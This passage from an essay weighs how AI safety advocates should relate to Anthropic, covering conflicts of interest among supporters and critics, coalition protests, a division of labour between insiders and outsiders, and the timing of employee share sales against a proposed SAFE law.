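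Jobs probably matter more than grants to individual researchers. Someone who hopes to work at Anthropic, or whose partner or closest friends work there, has reason to choose their words carefully even if nobody asks them to. But people who already think well of the company are also more likely to apply, so an employee who defends it may have held that view before being paid to work there.

Researchers could separate these explanations by surveying safety researchers anonymously about Anthropic and comparing the answers with what similar people say under their own names. A large difference would suggest fear. Researchers could also check whether people become more critical after selling their shares or leaving the field. Until then, readers can reasonably discount praise from people with a stake in the company, though they still have to answer those people's arguments.

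They should discount some of the criticism too, because some of the critics have business interests at stake. Igor Babuschkin, who signed the statement, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, hosts open models that compete with Claude. Verdon and Hotz both run technology companies that might suffer under rules Anthropic supports. These interests don't make the charges false.

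### One front or several

The argument for a united front is that politicians can easily ignore a divided movement. As long as some safety advocates praise Anthropic and others call it the company most likely to kill everyone, a legislator who would rather do nothing can quote either side against the other. Buterin also makes a moral case in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He thinks AI circles in the Bay Area have moved from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking, in which a few people who consider themselves good try to get ahead of everybody else. He believes a plan to protect humanity should be one that most of humanity could join.

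Joseph Miller, who helps organise PauseAI's protests in Britain, described planning a joint protest with Pull the Plug, a group concerned mainly with the harm AI does now. Miller thought it would be the first coalition protest between different kinds of AI activists. In Miller's experience, nearly everyone in AI safety favours such coalitions in theory but has misgivings when they meet partners who don't emphasise extinction. Miller himself was enthusiastic and found the other organisers sincere.

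The misgivings about these alliances have a practical basis. A group that opposes AI because of job losses might settle for compensation, and one that opposes Anthropic's billionaires might settle for a tax. Neither concession would make a superintelligence safer. Partners who want the same law have a reason to stay together until it passes, but those who share only an opponent can leave as soon as it offers them a concession.

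A division of labour lets campaigners demand a halt, evaluators inspect companies, and worried employees argue for caution from inside, without any of them having to endorse the others' choices. It worked reasonably well in September 2026, when Coxon's resignation attracted attention and colleagues who had stayed confirmed parts of his warning. The two sides also disagree less about whether employees should quit than their quarrel suggests. Mowshowitz, who attacked Alexander's defence of staying, conceded that their practical differences are "smaller than they may at first appear".

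But a division of labour works only if the insiders and outsiders want roughly the same thing. The Environmental Defense Fund and the McToxics campaigners both wanted the foam boxes gone. Anthropic wants to keep building frontier models, so for people seeking a halt it is a target that sometimes makes concessions. Their insiders are evaluators, sympathetic legislators and Anthropic's worried employees. People who regard the company as the movement's moderate wing risk counting its commercial success as their own progress.

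That argument applies less to people who want strict regulation but don't think a halt is needed. They and Anthropic may agree on evaluators and limits on the speed of development, and radicals who make those measures look mild would help them. If they deal with the company, they should follow the Environmental Defense Fund's example and take no money for it.

Outsiders can also help insiders by making it less risky for them to speak out. When campaigners circulated the 2025 statement against superintelligence, one of them urged researchers at AI companies to sign, partly because each additional name reduces the personal risk to colleagues who have already signed. The same person said that people could sign whether they hoped to build superintelligence safely or to stop anyone building it unsafely. The MisAnthropic Statement is much harder for insiders to support, because an Anthropic employee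 can hardly sign it and keep working there. The campaigners need worried employees, but the statement probably pushed some of them further away.

A statement supporting SAFE's limits on pace would have divided people differently. Soares, Irving and many Anthropic employees could plausibly have signed it, and Verdon presumably would not have. It would have looked less remarkable on the day of the flotation, but legislators could have acted on it, and Anthropic would have had to say whether it agreed.

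The timing will make cooperation harder. According to Pollard, many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, and by then Congress may well be debating SAFE. Safety groups could then be asking the same people to donate and to publicly support a law that might reduce the value of those donations.
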